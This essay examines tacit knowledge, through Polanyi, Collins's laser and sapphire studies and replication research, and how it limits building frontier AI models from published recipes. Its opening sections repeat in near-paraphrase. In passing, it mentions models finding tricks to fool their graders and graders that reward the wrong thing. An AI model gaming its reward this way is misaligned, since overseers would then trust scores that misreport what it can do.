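# Tacit engineering knowledge and the limits of written recipes for training frontier AI models

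## What tacit knowledge is and what a training recipe leaves unsaid

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through personal contact, and that nobody has put, or perhaps could put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can store and pass on in documents, code or data. Philosophers and sociologists drew the distinction from studying crafts, medicine and laboratory science. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because the few companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, publish little about how they do it, while other developers try to catch up using what is public.

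How close the others can get depends partly on money and chips. It also depends on whether the leaders' advantage comes from tricks they could write down or from skills their engineers could not put into words even if they tried. The difference matters most to a documents-only builder, a team that works from published material without help from anyone who has done the job.

### How developers train a model and what they publish

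A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To build one, engineers first collect text and code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much mathematics and code to include and how many languages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one. After every batch of text, a procedure called the optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error, which engineers call the loss. Midtraining continues this process for a shorter time on a richer mixture, typically with more mathematics, more code and longer documents.

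Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent. Engineers usually begin with fine-tuning on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a set of software tests or another model) scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Throughout, engineers evaluate the model by running it on test tasks, and they use the results to decide which version of everything else to keep.

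Here, a recipe is everything a developer publishes about this process: report, code, data description, settings and logs. For a closed model, this may be little more than test scores. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, though the developer may withhold the data and training code. A fully open model comes with weights, code and data, and some projects, such as Marin, also publish their logs. The table shows the usual pattern for an open-weight model with a fairly detailed report.

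| Stage | What the developer usually states | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Total tokens, broad types of source, names of the filtering steps | The documents, the filter thresholds, the exact mixture and the mixtures that lost to it |
| Pretraining | Model size and design, optimizer, main settings, number of tokens | How the team chose the settings, the order of the data, crashes and repairs, abandoned runs |
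| Midtraining | Kinds of data added, length of documents, number of tokens | The exact blend, and how the team judged that the stage had worked |
| Post-training | Order of the steps, name of the reinforcement learning method, types of task | The tasks and graders, the rules for discarding bad tasks, tricks the model found for fooling the grader |
| Evaluation | Final scores on public tests | Internal tests, and the scores of rejected versions |

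Anyone who downloads the weights can read the model's design from the files, but can learn very little from them about the items in the right-hand column.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Developers leave some things out of a training recipe on purpose and others because nobody thought of them. There may also be things that nobody could have put into words. That last idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, whose slogan "we can know more than we can tell" is the starting point of *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gave the example of a cyclist, who can keep her balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she does it. He also used the example of medicine. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi held that this is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside, and a doctor's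 skill at diagnosis keeps growing with practice long after she has finished the textbooks.

He explained this in terms of attention. A skilled person attends to the whole, such as staying upright or the patient's disease, and relies on many small movements or clues without attending to them. If she attends to the parts instead, her performance suffers, just as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

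What "cannot tell" means is less clear. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. He even gave a formula for cycling, in which a rider corrects a lean of angle α at speed v by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by that formula. In an article that *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses, the sociologist of science Harry Collins replied that a robot with much faster reactions might, so this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all".

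Polanyi also claimed, more broadly, that every explicit statement depends on the reader's tacit understanding. If so, every recipe has a tacit part. But tacit knowledge could give an AI laboratory a lead only if its own people have it and other competent engineers lack it.

### Five kinds, and then three

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, gave fieldworkers a usable definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in formulas, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. The words "or have not been" mean that the definition includes much that could be put into words. Collins was studying a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat, and he distinguished five kinds of knowledge that a visit to the other laboratory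 can transfer. The model-training examples that follow are invented.

Concealed knowledge is knowledge that an expert prefers not to share or that a journal has no room to print. A team might find that doubling the share of code late in training raises mathematics scores, and the company's lawyers might remove that figure from the report. Collins thought this kind of knowledge was philosophically uninteresting because only logistics and deliberate secrecy keep it from being shared.

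In mismatched salience, both sides are willing to communicate, but the expert does not see what the learner needs to be told and the learner does not know what to ask, because a new and difficult experiment has indefinitely many variables that could matter. Suppose a report states that the team shuffled its data. The team shuffled documents across the whole collection, because it did not occur to them to do anything else. A second team shuffles only within each file, so the model gets a long stretch of legal contracts and then a long stretch of football news. Training goes badly, and the second team cannot find out why from the report.

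Ostensive knowledge has to be taught by pointing or showing. For example, the loss sometimes jumps during a large training run, and a senior engineer might point to the plot and explain to a colleague that one jump is harmless while another calls for a restart from a saved copy of the model. The phrase "a sharp rise in the loss" fits both jumps, so it wouldn't teach the colleague to tell them apart.

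Unrecognized knowledge is something an expert does without knowing that it matters to the result. Suppose a team cleans its data with a script from an older project, and the script happens to delete badly translated pages. The team credits its good results to a new optimizer and publishes only that. A visitor who copied the whole workflow would also copy the script, without either side realizing that it mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses a comparable case from Collins's early fieldwork on lasers and objects that it is hard to see how something nobody knows can count as knowledge. That may be right as philosophy, but a team with the script would still have an advantage over a team that had only the published optimizer.

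The last kind is uncognized knowledge, which covers what people do without knowing how they do it, such as producing acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins added the word "uncognizable" because some thinkers hold that science will never fully explain such abilities, while others expect that it will. Taste is perhaps the closest equivalent in model training. A researcher immediately prefers one of two model answers, or feels that a result is too good and reruns the test, and the reasons she gives afterwards are partly guesswork.

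In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins reclassified tacit knowledge by the obstacle to writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of the relationships between particular people, who may keep secrets or misjudge what the other person needs. It includes the earlier concealed, mismatched, ostensive and unrecognized kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as in cycling. Collective tacit knowledge, such as a sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor, belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living among others who have it. The earlier uncognized kind is split between the somatic and the collective. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) applies the three names to details that machine-learning papers omit.

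Answering reviewers in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), Collins conceded that his earlier writings had mixed relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge together. He thought people cannot easily tell the three apart because all three feel the same to them and mostly occur together. The distinction he cared about was between relational and somatic knowledge, which people can in principle make explicit, and collective knowledge, which they cannot, "as far as we can foresee".

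### Secret, unwritten, unwritable

Someone who claims that a laboratory's lead is tacit may mean that the knowledge is secret, unwritten, or unwritable, and arguments often switch between these meanings. Secret knowledge stays secret until someone leaks it or the company decides to publish it. Unwritten knowledge takes more work to disclose, because someone must first ask the expert the right question or run an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component to measure its effect, to find out what there is to write. Unwritable knowledge would stay with the laboratory even if it published all its files and messages. Only unwritable knowledge supports the strong thesis that part of a laboratory's lead cannot be disclosed.

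Several critics have doubted that the first two are tacit knowledge. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, argues that the relational category does not belong, because what one person knows and has not told is explicit knowledge for her and simple ignorance for everyone else. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, focuses on the same category because it shows how unclear the border between tacit and explicit is. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommend that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should add for whom and when. This is useful when discussing AI companies. A data mixture can be a secret kept from competitors and a line in a settings file for the staff, while the reason for choosing it is unwritten and known only to three people on one team.

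Collins takes a position between the weak claims and the strong one. He argues that any single piece of relational knowledge can be made explicit, but not all of it at once, because nobody can know everything that everyone else knows, and there will always be things a field has not quite recognized yet. This implies that a leading AI laboratory probably has, at any given moment, some knowledge that it could not hand over in writing within a month, even though it could eventually write down each item. I expect that delay to matter a good deal in a field that changes quickly.

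## What tacit knowledge is and what a training recipe leaves unsaid

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through contact and have not put, or perhaps cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can store and pass on in documents, code or data. Philosophers and sociologists developed the distinction by studying crafts, medicine and laboratory science. It matters for artificial intelligence because the few companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, publish little about how they do it, while other developers try to catch up using what is public.

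How close others can get to the leaders depends partly on money and chips, and partly on what sort of knowledge the leaders have. That knowledge may be a trick that a company could write down or a skill that its engineers could not put into words. The difference matters most to a documents-only builder, a team that works from published material without help from anyone who has trained a frontier model.

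### How developers train a model and what they publish

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To build one, engineers first collect text and code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much mathematics, how much code and how many languages to include. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one. After every batch of text, a procedure called the optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the prediction error, or loss. Midtraining continues this process for a shorter time, typically with a larger share of mathematics and code and with longer documents.

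Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent. Engineers usually begin with fine-tuning on worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a set of software tests or another model) scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers evaluate the model throughout by running it on test tasks, and they use the results to decide which version of everything else to keep.

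A recipe here means everything a developer publishes about this process, including the report, code, data description, settings and logs. For a closed model, that may be little more than test scores. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, though the developer may withhold the data and training code. A fully open model comes with weights, code and data, and some projects, such as the open training effort Marin, publish their logs too. The table shows the usual pattern for an open-weight model with a fairly detailed report.

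| Stage | What the developer usually states | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Total tokens, broad types of source, names of the filtering steps | The documents, the filter thresholds, the exact mixture and the mixtures that lost to it |
| Pretraining | Model size and design, optimizer, main settings, number of tokens | How the team chose the settings, the order of the data, crashes and repairs, abandoned runs |
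| Midtraining | Kinds of data added, length of documents, number of tokens | The exact blend, and how the team judged that the stage had worked |
| Post-training | Order of the steps, name of the reinforcement learning method, types of task | The tasks and graders, the rules for discarding bad tasks, tricks the model found for fooling the grader |
| Evaluation | Final scores on public tests | Internal tests, and the scores of rejected versions |

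Anyone who downloads the weights can read the model's design from the files, but can learn very little from them about the items in the right-hand column.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Developers leave some of those things out on purpose and others because nobody thought of them. Others may be impossible to put into words. That last idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, whose slogan "we can know more than we can tell" is the starting point of *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gave the example of a cyclist, who can ride with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. He also used medicine as an example. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi held that this is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside, and a doctor's skill at diagnosis keeps growing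 with practice.

His explanation was that a skilled person attends to the whole, such as staying upright or the patient's disease, and relies on many small movements or clues without attending to them. If she switches her attention to the parts, she performs worse, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

The meaning of "cannot tell" is less clear. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. He later gave a formula for cycling, in which the rider corrects a lean of angle α at speed v by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by that formula. The sociologist of science Harry Collins replied, in an article that *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses, that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all", because a robot with much faster reactions might ride that way.

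Polanyi also claimed more broadly that every explicit statement depends on the reader's tacit understanding. If so, every recipe has a tacit part, even a simple one. But tacit knowledge could give an AI laboratory a lead only if its own people have it and other competent engineers lack it.

### Five kinds, and then three

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot or have not set out in formulas, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. This includes much that scientists could write down but haven't. Collins studied a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat, and he distinguished five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on by visiting each other's laboratories. The model-training examples that follow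 are invented.

Concealed knowledge is knowledge that an expert would rather not share or that a journal has no room to print. For example, a team might find that doubling the share of code late in training raises math scores, and the company's lawyers might then remove the figure from the report. Collins thought this kind of knowledge was philosophically dull because only logistics and deliberate secrecy prevent people from sharing it.

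Mismatched salience occurs when an expert is willing to share what they know and a learner is willing to ask, but the expert does not see what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask. This happens because a new and difficult experiment has indefinitely many variables that could matter. Suppose a report states that the team shuffled its data. The team shuffled all the documents in the collection together and never thought of doing anything else. A second team shuffles only within each file, so its model gets a long stretch of legal contracts and then a long stretch of football news. Training goes badly, and the second team cannot tell why from the report.

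Ostensive knowledge has to be conveyed by pointing or showing. For example, a senior engineer might point to two jumps in the loss curve of a large run and explain to a colleague that one is harmless and the other calls for a restart from a saved copy. A written description such as "a sharp rise in the loss" would fit both jumps, so it wouldn't teach the colleague to tell them apart.

Unrecognized knowledge is something an expert does that affects the result without the expert knowing that it does. Suppose a team cleans its data with a script from an older project, and the script happens to delete badly translated pages. The team credits its good results to a new optimizer and publishes the optimizer. A visitor who copied the whole workflow would get the script too, without either side noticing. Discussing a comparable case from Collins's early fieldwork on lasers, *Tacit Knowledge and Its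 Antonyms* objects that it is hard to see how something nobody knows can count as knowledge. That may be right as philosophy, but the script would still give the team an advantage over one that lacked it.

The last kind is uncognized knowledge, which covers things people do without knowing how, such as producing acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins added the word "uncognizable" because some thinkers hold that brain science will never explain such abilities, while others expect that it will. The closest equivalent in model training is perhaps taste. A researcher immediately prefers one of a model's two answers, or reruns a test because the result feels too good, and the reasons she gives afterwards are partly guesswork.

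In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins reclassified tacit knowledge by what prevents people from writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid because of the relations between particular people, who may keep secrets or misjudge what the other person needs. It includes the earlier concealed, mismatched, ostensive and unrecognized kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge, such as a sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor, belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living among others who have it. The earlier uncognized kind is divided between the somatic and the collective. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) has since applied the three names to details that machine-learning papers omit.

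Replying to reviewers in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), Collins conceded that his earlier writings had mixed all three kinds of tacit knowledge together, probably because they feel the same to the person who encounters them and mostly occur together. He wrote that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee".

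### Secret, unwritten, unwritable

Someone who claims that a laboratory's lead is tacit may mean that the knowledge is secret, unwritten, or unwritable, and arguments often switch between these meanings. Secret knowledge stays secret until somebody leaks it or the company publishes it. Unwritten knowledge takes more work to disclose, because somebody must first find out what there is to write, either by asking the expert the right question or by running an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component to measure its effect. Unwritable knowledge would stay with the laboratory even if it published every file and message it had. Only unwritable knowledge supports the strong thesis that a laboratory could not disclose part of its lead even if it wanted to.

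Critics have doubted that knowledge should be called tacit if it could be put into words but has not been shared. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, argues that this relational category does not belong under tacit knowledge, because what one person knows and has not told is explicit knowledge for her and ignorance for everyone else. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, focuses on the same category because it shows how unclear the border between tacit and explicit is. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommend that anyone who calls a piece of knowledge tacit or explicit say for whom and when. This is useful when describing AI companies, where a data mixture can be secret from competitors but written in a settings file for staff, while the reason for choosing it is unwritten and known only to three people on one team.

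Collins takes a position between the weak claims and the strong one. He argues that any single piece of relational knowledge can be made explicit, but not all of it at once, because nobody can know everything that everyone else knows and there will always be things a field has not yet recognized. This means that a leading AI laboratory probably has, at any given moment, some knowledge that it could not hand over in writing within a month, even though it could eventually write down each item. In a field that changes quickly, that delay may account for most of the laboratory's lead.

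The strong thesis has to rest on somatic or collective knowledge. Somatic knowledge plays little part here, because nearly everything that affects a training run passes through code, data and settings on a computer, which can keep a record of it. The record lacks judgement, for instance about which half-finished run should get more chips. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that being able to explain or implement a training component does not show that one knows what it will do to a run. The paper tests language models for that further knowledge on 682 real training runs. Each model saw the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the settings, description and code, and had to predict the rest. A small open model of 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on public runs, matched the best large one on smooth loss curves but trailed it on the noisy reward curves of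 reinforcement learning. So at least some of an engineer's feel for a curve can be passed on through logs, without anyone putting it into words.

The remaining category is collective knowledge, and philosophers dispute whether it exists. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* rejects the category and argues that a social account of people's capacities for understanding and interpretation can explain the same things. Taber objects that if people can pick up cues about what a situation requires, someone could in principle codify those cues and program a machine with them. Even if Collins is right that collective knowledge exists, it gives a group a lead only over rivals who do not share it. In the sapphire case, Collins thought that no uncognized knowledge had passed between the Russian and Scottish groups, because both already spoke the same broad "language of science". Similarly,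 engineers at rival AI companies have mostly read the same papers. The strong thesis would need a culture local to one laboratory that outsiders could not rebuild for themselves, such as a shared sense of which small result justifies a large run. Such a culture is possible, but the definitions do not establish that one exists.

### How difficult procedures become routine

Collins described four ways in which a procedure that once took special skill becomes ordinary. First, people in contact tell or show each other knowledge that was concealed, mismatched or ostensive, as an engineer who trains models would after changing employers and answering new colleagues' questions. Second, as the science advances, experts find out what they were doing right and can publish knowledge that had been unrecognized. Third, knowledge can spread through a community while remaining tacit, as newcomers pick up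 habits that neither they nor their teachers could list. Fourth, somebody may package the procedure so that users no longer need the skill, which is roughly what a public software library with sensible default settings does for model training.

A builder who works only from documents can't use the two routes that require personal contact. Published explanations and packaged tools are still available, but both tend to arrive late because somebody must first understand a method well enough to explain or automate it. The builder can therefore expect to find solutions to older problems but to have to work through current ones without help.

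### What an open choice costs

An incomplete recipe can be carried out in many different ways that give different results, and someone working without help has to search among them. A recipe that leaves 20 yes-or-no choices open allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions.

That number overstates the difficulty if the choices do not interact, meaning that each one changes the final loss by the same amount whatever the others are. The loss is then a simple sum, L = L₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a₂₀x₂₀, where each x is 0 or 1 and each a is the effect of one choice. The builder trains a baseline, flips one choice at a time, and keeps the flips that help. About 20 tests are enough, or somewhat more if chance differences between runs obscure the small effects.

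One-at-a-time testing can mislead when choices interact. Suppose A and B each make the model slightly worse alone but much better together. Testing them separately would reject both. If the builder allows for interactions between pairs, there are 190 pair effects to estimate as well as the 20 single effects, which takes at least 211 runs including the baseline. If any combination of choices can matter, the builder must test all of the roughly one million combinations to be certain of finding the best one. If each test takes one chip an hour, a thousand chips could run every combination in about six weeks. If each test costs a million dollars, the 21 runs for one-at-a-time testing cost $21 million, the 211 runs cost $211 million, and the full search costs more than $1 trillion.

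Real training choices interact. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared datasets by training small models on them, a common practice, and found that a minor change in the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) could change which dataset looked better. A builder who picks the data before tuning the learning rate may keep the wrong data, and the error can carry over to the large model.

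Some evidence points the other way. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws, the regular curves along which loss falls as models grow, in models that start at 4 million parameters and train in under an hour on a single chip. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and 16 were still too few. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small tests thus misled mainly when the experimenters tuned too little. Larger models were also less sensitive to their settings. The share of randomly drawn combinations that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million, and the number of individual settings that effectively mattered fell towards one. If that pattern continues in larger models, many of a recipe's 20 open choices would hardly matter.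 But Lourie and colleagues stopped at 268 million parameters, far below frontier size. They also held the data fixed, which is the part published recipes tend to describe most vaguely, and they expect research on data to need different techniques.

The harm from a missing detail thus depends on how long it takes to notice the error. A mistake that crashes the program wastes minutes. Badly shuffled data may show up in the loss within hours. A grader that rewards the wrong thing can produce rising scores for weeks, until somebody tries the finished model on real work. Zhao and colleagues found that no forecasting method they tried, language model or otherwise, could reliably predict which runs would eventually fail. Adding related runs to the prompt did cut the forecasting error on loss curves by 39%. A laboratory with years of its own runs on file has related runs to draw on that a newcomer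 lacks, although those files are explicit knowledge, which the laboratory could publish.

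## Field studies of laboratories copying a laser and a crystal measurement

Fieldwork is needed to find out how often a missing detail stops a competent team. In the classic field study, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build a laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had invented. He disguised the laboratories' names and called the Canadian one Origin.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

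In the late 1960s, physicists tried to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. At higher pressures, though, the electric discharge that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas, as it needs to. Origin solved this with the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser. It used pulses too short for an arc to build up, and it sent the discharge across the laser's axis, which kept the voltage manageable. The first one worked early in 1968, but military classification kept it secret until 1970. The laser was small, and Collins put the cost of the equipment at £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler of its two versions could build another in a few days.

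In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, by asking each one who else was doing it. This method could easily miss a laboratory that had built the laser from the journals and was in touch with nobody, which would have refuted him. So he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, which turned up three of the seven, went through applications to the Science Research Council, which turned up four, and searched for papers that cited the original articles, which turned up one. None of these checks found a new laboratory. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Success was easy to judge because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

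Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory in the study except Origin had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Collins mapped twelve main transfers of knowledge, and in four of them somebody had gone to work or study at the source laboratory for a time. Most of the links grew out of an existing acquaintance. One came about because a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of somebody in another department of the source laboratory.

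In all twelve successful transfers, the laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser of its own. Twice, people told Collins that they had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed. Two failures are weak evidence that someone who has never built a laser cannot teach the skill, although the successful transfers are consistent with that rule.

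Contact did not guarantee success either, because the people who had working lasers didn't fully understand them. A developer of the more complex version told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked, all contradicting each other. A physicist from Origin once realized that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (its tendency to resist sudden changes in current). Physicists at the time thought this quite insignificant, so the laser's owners could not have told a visitor about it. He noticed it only because of his previous experience.

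The electrodes caused a different problem. For one design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the metal and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found this impossible. It had not been told that a rough shape would do. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that talking to one another would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

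The hardest episode to interpret involves a British group outside the sample, which built what it believed was an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy failed, and the group gave up without being able to explain why. Everyone may have missed some vital difference between the two lasers, or the copy may have been accurate and the design unreliable. Another physicist told Collins that the big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. If each day is independent, a perfect copy of such a laser would fail five days in a row about a third of the time.

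### How much of it was secrecy

Some of the physicists did not want readers to be able to copy their work. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that you have done the work but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other respondents thought the early articles would have misled a builder more than they helped, and Collins judged that they were meant to claim priority and little else. Some physicists were also guarded with visitors to their laboratories. One said that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Several answered whatever a visitor asked but volunteered nothing, which turned mismatched salience into a way of keeping secrets.

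Competition explains much of this. Grimbledon, a government defence laboratory, gave the most help in Britain, and it was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others. The remaining six hardly cooperated. When Collins told them who else was working on the laser, they arranged no new contacts, and when he deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, nobody followed it up.

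So builders who relied on papers failed partly because the papers' authors never meant to teach. A better test of what cannot be written down would have competent people work from a complete description by an author with no reason to hold back. Collins's study includes something close to this. Origin and another North American laboratory had sold rights in their designs to two Canadian firms, so they had every reason to pass on all they knew. They supplied both engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy. The consultancy suggests that they did not expect the drawings to be enough, though it may simply be a normal part of such a deal.

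A later article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* gave scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and even instructions for making the cutting tool. An American university laboratory had begun to build the laser from it when Collins published. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to contract the machining out. Collins wrote that the outcome should be interesting. In his 2021 interview with Physics Today, he said that everyone who tried to build the laser from written articles had failed, but he did not mention this attempt. Even a success would not have shown that the article was sufficient on its own, because the laboratory had also spoken to the authors.

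In the interview, Collins also said that the journals had contained "very good information", whereas in 1974 he had found that they contained almost none that a builder could use. He described a different problem with inductance, too. Builders who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. This is a clearer example of tacit knowledge than anything in the 1974 paper, because a circuit diagram shows connections but not distances. It may be a separate incident, or the story may have become neater over fifty years of retelling. On the quality of the early articles, the 1974 account is safer to rely on, since Collins wrote it while builders were still complaining about them.

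Collins allowed that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading about it, so the builders' failures did not show that personal contact was strictly necessary. He also noted that Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more complex version. He warned that he had chosen a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so physicists had not picked up the relevant habits during their training, and the work was experimental, so differences in skill were visible in the hardware.

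The study establishes that a small group of capable laboratories, with only thin and sometimes misleading papers, learned from other people how to build the laser. It cannot determine how much of their difficulty came from information that was kept secret, information that nobody had written down, or knowledge that could not be written down. But in the cases where someone eventually found what had been missing (the transformer, the electrodes, the long wire), the missing information was easy to write down.

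### Twenty years to ring a crystal

The sapphire case is closer to a test without secrecy, because by the end the two sides were trying to help each other. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly it loses energy when it vibrates. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. For an object that vibrates f times a second, Q = πfτ, where τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because they would add less noise to the signal.

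Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 4×10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature for about twenty years. Groups elsewhere, including Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow, had got no higher than about 5×10⁷. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the Moscow figure corresponds to a τ of about 53 minutes and the others to less than seven. (Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, which does not fit that frequency.)

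To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp that holds the thread, or the remaining air, so nearly every mistake makes the reading too low. A Western group with a low reading could not tell whether its technique was poor, its crystal was poor, or the Moscow number was wrong. The Russians added to the doubt by letting people think they might have special crystals grown for the military.

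In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, trying twenty different suspensions, but never measured a Q above 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week. In mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first in the West, though still well short of 4×10⁸. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, so the result did not depend on Russian sapphire.

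The Glasgow group learned several ordinary techniques from Checkhov. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in sympathy and drain energy. For exploratory runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time of two and a half hours. He used fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire the group had used. The thread needed a little grease, which he supplied by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The group adopted the ear method and found that the results depended on whose ear was used, so they began recording in the laboratory notebook which colleague had greased each thread.

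Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal and gave pork fat as an example. It also contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily have taken it for a rough sketch. Readers had no way to tell that these details mattered more than the others in the book. Other details could not be put into words. One of the Glasgow physicists looked at the band of grease on a crystal and judged that there was slightly too little, but he could explain his judgment only as a feel he had gained from doing it before.

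### Trust and the decision to keep trying

The leader of the Glasgow group thought they had mainly learned patience from Checkhov. Before he came, they would get the same reading several times in a morning and be tempted to accept it as the true value. Checkhov would go on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts, before he believed such a result.

Patience of this kind makes sense only for someone who believes that a better result exists. The Glasgow group had never seen a high Q, in Moscow or at home, and the one crystal that was supposed to show it had turned out to be the wrong one. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, such a sequence of events would almost count as disproof. The group carried on because they had watched Checkhov work and seen him correctly predict when a change would make the reading worse. Collins concludes that repeating a result creates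 trust, but that trust must also come first, because without it nobody would make the effort a difficult repetition takes.

Collins proposes a partial substitute for meeting the experimenter. Scientists could report in a sentence or two how hard the work was, including how many months and failed runs came before the first success and how many runs a new sample still takes. A reader who knew that the first success had taken 165 runs (his invented figure) would not give up after twenty.

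The visits do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Checkhov brought silk thread and a better crystal as well as his skill, and his presence prompted a week of unusually hard work, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In July 1999, a month after the Glasgow result, an Australian group briefly mentioned an independent replication that used tungsten wire, so contact may not have been essential. However, a member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which is good evidence that the skill had passed to him.

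### Psychologists who tried to follow the protocol

The physicists in these studies worked from papers that gave little detail, but many psychologists now publish their materials, data and code so that others can repeat their work. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) examined whether Collins's observations still hold under these conditions. They followed 16 Dutch-funded replication projects, mostly in psychology and neighbouring fields. They interviewed the leader of each project and about 20 other researchers, and watched the work in six projects.

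Many of the replicators expected to work from the instructions alone, but they had to ask the original authors what a vague phrase meant or what a paper had left out. One researcher, who worked with scanner data, thought the original paper was good but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors, because it is so hard to write down every detail. Her case is the closest to machine learning, since the difficulty lay in data analysis rather than manual skill. She and a colleague also found that one of the original results appeared with the old method of analysis but disappeared with newer tools.

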